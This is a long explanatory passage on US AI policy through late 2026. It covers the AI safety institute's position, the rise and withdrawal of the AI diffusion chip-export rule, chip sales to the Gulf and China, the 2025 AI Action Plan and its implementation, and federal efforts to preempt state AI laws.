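The British institute's extra capacity shows in the safety documents that developers publish with their models. According to Transformer, the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none from the American ones. The American institute may have passed on findings privately. Bills in Congress would raise its budget and establish it in law, but none had passed when Transformer wrote in July.

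Money does not fully explain the institute's limited influence. According to Transformer, it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government used export controls to force the model offline. But that decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders, and the test results appear to have had little effect on it.

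### Reporting to the White House

In the autumn, the administration asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press on condition of anonymity. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement, but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from outside advisers.

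Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry, affecting decisions in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope for such institutions is that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will make policy. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

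The critics are right about the danger of White House interference, but it predates the new arrangement. The White House had reportedly removed a director, ordered a notice deleted and stopped the reports while the institute answered only to the Commerce Department. No statute protected the institute's independence, which rested on custom and NIST's reputation. An informal line to the White House makes such interference easier to carry out and harder for outsiders to trace, because there is no written rule on who may block a finding.

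Britain's experience gives some support to the argument for prominence. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and according to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. Its closeness to political leaders has not stopped it from finding flaws that developers then publicly acknowledge. The American institute, which officials had shut out of interagency meetings in the summer, could gain from similar access.

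So far the gains are hypothetical. When the Associated Press described the arrangement on 8 November, the institute had no new money, no permanent director and no permission to resume its reports. If it can again publish what it finds in American models, as it did with Claude and o1 in 2024, the optimists will have a good case. Until then the critics have the stronger argument, because outsiders cannot check unpublished findings.

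## The AI diffusion rule and the sale of chips abroad

The Commerce Department can stop an American company from selling chips abroad, though it cannot make the company submit a model for testing. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods need an export license. The Biden administration had aimed its chip licensing mainly at China, but in its last full week it extended the licensing worldwide.

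The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, came out on 13 January 2025. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces the official text, which gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply and until January 2026 to meet some of the security standards.

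### Three groups of countries

The rule grew out of frustration with licensing one deal at a time. In 2023 the bureau began to require licenses for chips going to several countries besides China, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Officials worried that Chinese organizations were renting computing power abroad or building data centers there through shell companies. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes how G42, an Emirati technology company, got its Nvidia chips only after months of talks, in which it gave up its Chinese investments, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. American officials liked the result but could not repeat the process for every country.

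They replaced it with three groups, which Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) sets out in detail:

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no limits | Almost no limits |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Switzerland, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and almost two dozen NATO members | Licenses likely up to a national cap and unlikely above it | Only from companies based in the allied group, and only to secure facilities |
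| Embargoed | Countries under US arms embargoes, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau | Licenses very unlikely | None |

Under the AI diffusion rule, a company's treatment depended on the location of its ultimate parent as well as the destination of the chips, so a Chinese firm could not get allied treatment by opening an office in Germany.

Large data-center companies could avoid the national caps by becoming trusted operators, which the rule called "validated end users." A company from the allied group, such as Amazon or Microsoft, could apply once for permission to build in most countries. It then had to meet security standards, keep no more than 25% of its computing power outside the allied group, and put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company from the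 middle group, such as G42, needed separate permission for each country. Its quarterly limits allowed clusters about a year behind the size the bureau thought the most advanced training would need.

The rule also created the first American export controls on model weights. They covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, that had taken 10^26 or more operations to train, the threshold in the Biden executive order. The controls exempted models with published weights and any closed model weaker than the best of these, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. The bureau claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on chips subject to its export controls. Gibson Dunn doubted that the bureau could enforce this abroad, since it already lacked the means to enforce its earlier claims of this kind. The exemption for open models left a larger gap,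 because a developer could still publish the weights of a dangerous model.

### What Switzerland could have bought

The bureau measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Each middle-group country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates this to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 15,800 TPP each.

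The bureau would normally have approved Swiss orders up to that total, and an agreement between the Swiss and American governments could have doubled the cap. A Swiss university could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count toward these limits. A trusted American operator could also have built data centers in Switzerland under its own permission, with up to 7% of its chips there. An operator that owned the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide could have put 70,000 in Switzerland, more than the national cap.

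If Switzerland had put all 50,000 chips into one cluster, the cluster would have had about half the capacity at which the Biden executive order required owners to report it. It could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days at full speed, or in two or three months at realistic speeds. Under the cap, Switzerland could therefore still have trained a model as large as the biggest of early 2025, but it could not have kept up as developers moved to clusters of several hundred thousand chips.

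### A lever over the location of training

A government that regulates or halts frontier training has to stop developers from moving the work to a country with looser rules. The diffusion rule would have made this easier by keeping most of the largest clusters in the United States and 18 allied countries and requiring trusted operators elsewhere to accept audits and report to the bureau. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control over the ability to develop the most capable systems. A treaty on frontier training would then have depended mainly on about twenty governments that already cooperate. The rule mattered more directly to strategies that depend on denying chips to rivals.

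But the rule set no safety conditions for the models. The bureau would have asked where a company put its chips and how well it guarded them, but an American company could have trained any model it liked in the United States. The rule would have helped a safety plan only under an administration that wanted to use it that way.

### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, promised to share American AI with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries. The same day, the bureau told exporters to check more carefully that their customers were not passing technology to China.

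An agency cannot repeal a regulation with a press release, so the rule formally remained in place, but the bureau did not enforce it. Companies had to decide for themselves how much of it to follow. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release was a rule, Pillsbury reports. The bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

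The diffusion rule had rewritten the license requirements for advanced chips, so when the bureau stopped enforcing it without fully repealing it, this left a loophole that let sellers supply Chinese companies' operations outside China. The department closed the loophole in May 2026 with guidance issued on a weekend. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the intervening year. Data centers that already had such chips could keep using them.

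The bureau formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing that it would. The notice, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the bureau had never enforced the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), two parts of the rule survive: a license exception for companies that develop and make chips, and the worldwide reach of American controls over foreign-made advanced chips. The export category for model weights is gone. Officials still have other export powers, including those they used to force an Anthropic model offline.

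### Chips for the Gulf and for China

Instead of applying a single formula, the administration made deals with individual governments and companies. On 15 May 2025, the day exporters would have had to start complying with the diffusion rule, President Trump and the president of the UAE unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a five-gigawatt AI data-center campus. Under preliminary terms reported in the press, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. G42's annual share would have been about twice the number of H100s that the diffusion rule had allowed the whole country over three years, although G42 could also have sought a trusted operator's allowance under the rule.

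Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so each company's allowance was larger than a middle-group country's cap. Two weeks before the rule was withdrawn, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had advised the government to make small sales easy everywhere but keep some kind of cap on the UAE and Saudi Arabia, since both had the means to overtake the United States.

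The administration also began to promote exports directly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes a July 2025 order that set up the American AI Exports Program. The program supports packages of American chips, data systems, models, security tools and applications for allies and partners. The packages must still comply with export controls. Biden's officials had planned to ration American chips and bargain with them, but Trump's wanted other countries to build on American technology before they built on China's.

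Policy toward China changed direction more often. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 needed a license too, and in July it relented. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government.

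In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security turned the H200 decision into a regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now judge applications for chips of this class case by case. According to Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each batch, the buyer must guard the chips and screen its own customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of that product's shipments to US customers. Because the chips pass through the United States for testing, the government can collect its share through a 25% import tariff that the president imposed in the same week.

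The limit on volume is loose. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so for every 100,000 H200s that American customers buy, the bureau could license 50,000 for China, as many as the diffusion rule would have let Switzerland import in three years. Administration officials argued that selling China second-best chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The argument is somewhat persuasive for the H20 but less so for the H200, which is good enough to train strong models. The revenue share does not affect security, since paying the Treasury does not change what a Chinese laboratory can do with the chips.

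### The rules in December 2026

The November 2026 rule that removed the diffusion rule kept one of its aims, stopping Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they could not import. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if they know the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, and linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The bureau exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

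The rule restores the older license requirements for countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies building in those five countries are exempt if exporters report the sales. The bureau also threatened penalties, such as import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion. There are no national caps, and American companies no longer face a limit on the share of their computing power they may place abroad.

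*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual because export controls are the Commerce Department's job. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days before the rule was issued, after reports about his personal conduct that also involved an associate at Megaspeed, a Chinese company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that this associate helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

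John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

### Chip provisions in the defense bill

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to write some chip controls into law by adding three measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports the Chinese government's protest. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the White House to remove or soften the measures. Senator Warren warned that the companies' profits might be put ahead of national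 security.

The lobbying appears to have failed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three chip bills to the final text. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it.

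The Overwatch Act would change little at first, because the January 2026 rule does not allow Blackwell sales and H200 sales could still be approved case by case. But for 18 months it would prevent the president from trading Blackwell chips for revenue or negotiating concessions, a limit that no other chip control of 2025 or 2026 imposed.

### Chinese suppliers and the American lead

The companies that fought the diffusion rule hardest stood to lose sales. Oracle called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry", and Nvidia lobbied against it. Their more serious argument was that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei to avoid American caps and paperwork. The Diplomat (2025) objected that the rule would create a two-tier world and might have the opposite of its intended effect. The rule also insulted friendly countries by placing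 Portugal and Poland in the same group as Saudi Arabia.

Biden's officials had considered the danger but thought it unlikely. They saw no evidence that China could export large numbers of AI chips. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data center outside China with its own advanced chips, and Chinese companies were smuggling in Western chips because they could not get enough at home. The officials were right on the evidence available in January 2025, though the US advantage would have shrunk as Chinese production grew. Nobody can check the critics' prediction because the bureau never enforced the rule.

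Supporters of the rule included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. CNAS called computing power America's "most defensible advantage" and warned that smuggling was already eroding it. In this view, dropping the rule gave up part of that advantage.

Defenders of the diffusion rule overstate what it protected. Most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States, and the embargo on China did not depend on the rule. Selling H200s to China threatens the American lead more than 50,000 extra chips in Switzerland would. But the defenders were right about remote access and resale. The administration went eighteen months without a comprehensive rule on either problem, then wrote its own, with license requirements for five countries that the diffusion rule would have capped.

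## The July 2025 AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan for achieving AI dominance, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", on 23 July 2025, one day after the deadline in Executive Order 14179. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), as the main staff drafter of the 28-page document.

The plan has no legal force of its own. It recommends actions that federal agencies can carry out only with their existing powers and money, unless Congress gives them more. On the day of its release, President Trump signed three executive orders that turned some of the recommendations into instructions.

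### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OSTP accepted public comments for the plan from 6 February to 15 March 2025. NITRD's official record lists 10,068 responses.

OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the Commerce Department on testing, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", in return for federal protection from state AI laws. It complained that state lawmakers had introduced 781 AI bills that year by early March. It wanted protection above all from state rules on the security of frontier models, and gave California's vetoed SB 1047 as its example. It conceded in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. On exports, OpenAI proposed keeping the diffusion rule's three groups of countries but moving many more countries into the top group and abolishing the national caps. It also asked the government to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted material.

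Anthropic (2025) expected AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and wanted the government to be able to test such systems quickly. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national-security tests with the intelligence agencies, and give the testers classified computers. It also argued that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national-security risks, the government should require developers to test for them. It did not ask for preemption.

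The two companies disagreed most about chips. Anthropic wanted to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 to China and lower the diffusion rule's license-free limit of about 1,700 H100s. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies.

Each company got part of what it wanted. The plan gives the institute a large role in testing, as both had asked, but does not call on Congress to preempt state laws. It also leaves out copyright, which Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* calls a surprising snub to the industry. Anthropic did not get what it wanted on the H20, since the administration agreed to resume sales that same month. Other submissions match parts of the plan just as closely. IFP, a think tank, had proposed large research projects on AI reliability and more government capacity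 to evaluate models, and the plan has sections on both. With 10,000 responses, these overlaps do not show which comments influenced the plan.

### The three parts and the companion orders

The plan's parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text, which assigns most measures to a lead agency. The main ones outside the safety passages are these:

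| Part | Measure | Who acts | Legal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI | OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | A public call for complaints; an earlier order on deregulation |
| Innovation | Buy only language models free of "ideological bias" | OMB and all agencies | Executive Order 14319; contract terms |
| Innovation | Promote open-weight models | Commerce Department, National Science Foundation (NSF) | Meetings with industry; shared computing for researchers |
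| Innovation | Invest in robots, drones and advanced factories | Defense, Commerce, Energy, NSF | Grants; the Defense Production Act |
| Infrastructure | Speed up permits for data centers and power plants | White House environmental council, Environmental Protection Agency, federal permitting council | Executive Order 14318; exemptions under environmental law |
| Infrastructure | Offer federal land for data centers | Interior, Energy, Defense | Executive Order 14318; existing land laws |
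| Infrastructure | Set standards for high-security data centers | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | Technical standards |
| Diplomacy and security | Export packages of American AI | Commerce, State | Executive Order 14320; federal loans, guarantees, investment and insurance |
| Diplomacy and security | Control the parts of chipmaking machines | Commerce | New export-control rules |
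| Diplomacy and security | Check where advanced chips are | Commerce, OSTP, National Security Council | None yet; the agencies are to "explore" it |

The Defense Production Act appears here as a source of funding for manufacturers, not as a way to make developers report on their models.

*Executive Order 14318* (White House, 2025), the permitting order, covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines, turbines and chip factories that serve them. Sponsors can qualify by committing $500 million or adding 100 megawatts of demand, and four cabinet secretaries can also admit projects at their discretion. Federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost will not normally trigger an environmental review. The order also revoked President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which Trump had left in place on his first day.

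The White House's procurement order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not correct the problem can lose the contract and be charged for shutting the system down. The order applies only to government purchases, but the largest developers all want federal customers. Caleb Withers pointed out in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that the plan opposes only "top-down" bias. Models often pick up leanings from their training data without any decision by the developer, and officials will struggle to distinguish these from top-down bias.

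The export order, *Executive Order 14320* (White House, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose export packages for named countries, and the department picks which packages get priority for federal financing.

Two of the Action Plan's infrastructure and security measures could also serve transition plans. A national project would need data centers that can resist the most capable foreign intelligence services. Chips that report their location, which the Action Plan proposes in order to catch smugglers, would help the inspectors of a treaty to halt AI development.

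### The safety passages

The plan contains more on safety than Vice President Vance's Paris speech had suggested it would. According to one section, the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood, and developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. The section calls for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a program with the institute and NSF on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model within set limits), and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail. The plan also proposes a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses.

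The plan justifies the research program on the grounds that the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behavior they cannot predict. It does not mention the risk of a model escaping its developers' control. The research is largely the same for either concern, since a method that explains a model's mistakes may also reveal deception. The plan sets no budget for the program.

A second section covers evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do and how reliably. NIST would write guidelines so that agencies could run their own evaluations, and would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. The Energy Department and NSF would pay for secure sites where developers can test systems in realistic conditions. The plan comes closest to regulating AI through testing where it suggests that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law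 to AI.

The plan puts testing for national-security risks under diplomacy and security. The institute would work with developers to evaluate whether their frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan argues that American models are ahead, so their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. It does not describe what should happen if a model fails.

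The biosecurity measure is stricter. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, and careful companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use only suppliers that do this screening. It also calls for enforcement, rather than relying on suppliers to declare voluntarily that they comply. OSTP would help suppliers share data about suspicious customers, so that a buyer turned away by one company cannot simply go to another.

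Finally, the plan prepares for AI failures in critical services. NIST and the institute would work with industry to add AI to the standards and equipment of incident-response teams. The government's cybersecurity agency would revise its playbooks so that security chiefs consult their agency's AI officers after an incident. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a center for sharing information about threats to AI systems, but the plan would not require developers to report incidents.

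Of these measures, only the DNA rule would create a binding duty, which would fall on research institutions. AEI's *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* makes a related criticism from the right, that the plan is "conspicuously silent" on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

### The measures against regulation

The plan opens with a section on removing "red tape". It calls for repealing federal rules and reviewing every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, began under Biden, to ensure that none rests on a theory of liability that "unduly" burdens AI. The review also covers the commission's finished orders and settlements. NIST is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use.

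The plan directs the Office of Management and Budget to make sure that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary AI funding, and that they limit the funding if the state's rules may hinder the funding's effectiveness. It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to assess whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The plan says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it does not define "prudent" or "burdensome" laws.

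Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw the funding measure as a way to get much of the effect of the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier. How much it deters states depends on how broadly officials interpret "AI-related" funding, and Chilukuri expected that category to grow as agencies adopt AI. A state might hesitate to pass a law that put its research grants at risk, and hesitate more if the law put money for schools or hospitals at risk.

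The plan's safety passages rarely conflict with its measures against regulation, because the safety passages place few demands on developers. The exception is state law, since a state that required companies to publish their safety tests could lose federal money, and the plan includes no federal requirement to replace the state's.

### Ten recommendations against the Biden order

The table compares ten of the plan's recommendations with Executive Order 14110.

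| Recommendation in the 2025 plan | Beside the Biden order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research on interpretability, control and robustness | The order also sought more reliable and secure AI, mostly through guidance and tests | Fits |
| Test frontier models for weapons and hacking risks | The order wanted the same tests, and made companies report their results | Fits, without the duty to report |
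| Require DNA screening for federally funded research | The order began this policy | Fits, with stronger enforcement |
| Continue the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power | The order launched the pilot | Fits |
| Study AI's effect on jobs and retrain workers | The order commissioned studies on the same subject | Fits |
| Prepare critical services for AI failures | The order also covered critical infrastructure and leaned toward mandatory guidelines | Fits |
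| Remove diversity and misinformation from NIST's risk framework | The order made civil rights one of its main subjects | Reverses |
| Review FTC cases that burden AI companies | The order encouraged the commission to use its powers on AI | Reverses |
| Repeal federal rules that hinder AI | The order told agencies to write new guidance and rules | Reverses |
| Limit funds for states with burdensome AI laws | The order left state laws alone | No counterpart |

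The score of six out of ten depends on which ten were chosen, so it doesn't measure the whole plan. The division within the table is more informative. The plan kept the parts of Biden's policy in which the government pays for research, tests models or prepares for emergencies, and dropped or reversed the parts that put pressure on companies. None of its recommendations would restore developers' duty to report.

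### How safety researchers and critics received it

Many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI were relieved by the plan. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* that the plan was much better than expected and its proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". Mowshowitz later accepted the criticism that the post should have said more plainly how bad the administration's overall course was. The newsletter Transformer ran the headline *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. A Lawfare writer who attended AI gatherings on Capitol Hill over the following days reported that the safety provisions had pleasantly surprised many worried people there. LawAI, a legal research institute, particularly welcomed the sections on national-security testing and interpretability.

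Anthropic approved of the same sections, but in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* it asked for a national standard, missing from the plan, that would require leading developers to publish their safety tests and assessments of catastrophic risk. It also objected to the H20 sales and opposed blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act.

The Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, was glad that the administration acknowledged risks such as bioweapons. Its director, Anthony Aguirre, objected to the continued reliance on voluntary commitments, according to The Verge Today's *Trump ai action plan explainer*.

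Civil-liberties and consumer groups were much more hostile. EPIC argued in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) that the funding measure revived parts of the defeated moratorium. *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* (Branch, Beller and Slocum, 2025) described a decisive turn away from oversight. A coalition called for relief from "tech monopolies" in a joint statement reported by MeriTalk. ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, took a middle position in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*. It praised the measures that reduce risk but warned that the rules on state funding and "objective" models could make a largely bipartisan subject partisan.

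Much of the disagreement arose because the safety researchers compared the plan with what Vance had said in Paris, while the civil-society groups compared it with Biden's policy. The researchers were right that the plan included useful work, but its effect depended on agencies doing that work, and the administration did not stress safety. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, testified at a House hearing in January 2026 (committee charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), Kratsios reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology.

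### What agencies had carried out

Georgetown University's CSET (2025) keeps a tracker of which agency is responsible for each provision, last updated in November 2025. The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, went further and looked for public evidence of results. Its audit divides the plan into 103 recommendations and runs to 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
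| Complete | 7 |
| Partly carried out | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| No public evidence either way | 33 |

Agencies had completed or partly carried out 59% of the recommendations. The audit counts a recommendation as complete when an agency has produced the required document or program, even if it has had no effect. Some of the 33 unverifiable recommendations may involve classified work.

Agencies moved fastest where they could act alone. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, set up a service that gives agencies access to commercial AI systems. OMB issued its guidance on unbiased models, which, according to CDO Magazine, lets vendors submit training summaries and test scores instead of model weights to prove compliance. NSF announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories, and its computing program for academics has supported more than 600 research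 teams. But the government has not created the market in computing power that the plan proposed to help start-ups.

The infrastructure measures had produced many procedures but little construction. Two data-center projects had entered the fast-track permitting process. The Energy Department had chosen four federal sites and offered about $1.9 billion for power line upgrades. The Wilson Center found no completed data centers or new power supply that it could credit to the plan, and blamed the difficulty of building in America more than the administration. The export program had drawn 78 applications by late August, but the Commerce Department had not yet named a priority package.

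The plan's safety passages have a weaker record. In its audit, the Wilson Center counted the institute's evaluations of Chinese models among the more advanced parts of the plan, but could not tell whether any agency had used the results. That part has regressed since the audit because the institute no longer publishes its research.

The Wilson Center's audit found no new government-wide rule on DNA screening with the enforcement the plan had called for, and no system for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. The Biden administration's 2024 framework still applies, and under it suppliers only attest that they screen. More than a year after the plan's release, its one binding safety measure had not replaced the voluntary declarations it was meant to end. The audit does not discuss the interpretability program, the information-sharing center or the incident-response work, so it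 does not show whether agencies have begun them.

The measures against state regulation then went further. In December 2025 a new executive order tied the review of state AI laws to federal grants, and in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge such laws in court.

The administration has kept adding to the plan. Its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists later orders alongside the plan, including the November 2025 Genesis Mission, which promotes the use of AI in science, and the June 2026 order on testing. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that an agreement with AI companies was added on 29 September 2026, and that Vice President Vance again said the administration preferred working with them to regulating them. The November 2026 chip rule is closer to the original text,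 which asked for tighter checks in countries where buyers might divert American chips to China.

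## The attempts to override state AI laws

The Action Plan's threat to state funding was one of several federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Republican leaders and the White House have also used a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order, lawsuits and proposals for a federal statute. After President Trump revoked the Biden order, only states were writing binding safety rules for frontier developers. Blocking state laws without passing a federal one would leave these developers with no binding safety rules.

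### The state laws at stake

Of the state laws already in force, California's SB 53 is the most demanding for frontier developers. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. The framework must cover, among other things, independent assessments, protection of unreleased model weights and plans for responding to incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Before releasing a model, developers must publish a report on its abilities, intended uses and risks. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and allows 72 hours for incident reports. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, on the transparency and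 accountability of the largest models. Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required the makers and users of software for decisions such as mortgage lending, university admissions and hiring to disclose information about their systems and take steps to prevent biased results.

California, New York and Illinois regulate the dangers that transition plans address, while Colorado regulated ordinary business software. The administration's lawyers have concentrated on Colorado, but the bills in Congress would mostly affect the other three.

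### The moratorium and the defense bill

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a large budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and automated decision systems. The ban covered both existing and future laws, and the bill put no federal rules in their place.

The ban's sponsors used a budget bill because such bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 votes to end debate. But Senate rules exclude provisions that have no real effect on federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. A state would have had to suspend its AI laws to share in $500 million that the bill added to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet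 connections in poorly served areas. Democrats warned that the wording could also endanger the $42 billion Congress had already given the program.

Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban far too blunt because AI was changing so fast. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

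The Senate was less opposed to preemption than the vote suggests. Cruz and other supporters of preemption joined the majority after the compromise collapsed, and many Republicans still wanted a national standard.

Republicans tried again within five months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, and President Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. Members of both parties objected, and the leadership left the provision out of the final text in December.

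### The executive order of 11 December 2025

President Trump then acted without Congress. *Executive Order 14365* directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to sue over state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order suggested suing on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, was preempted by existing federal rules, or was otherwise illegal. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.

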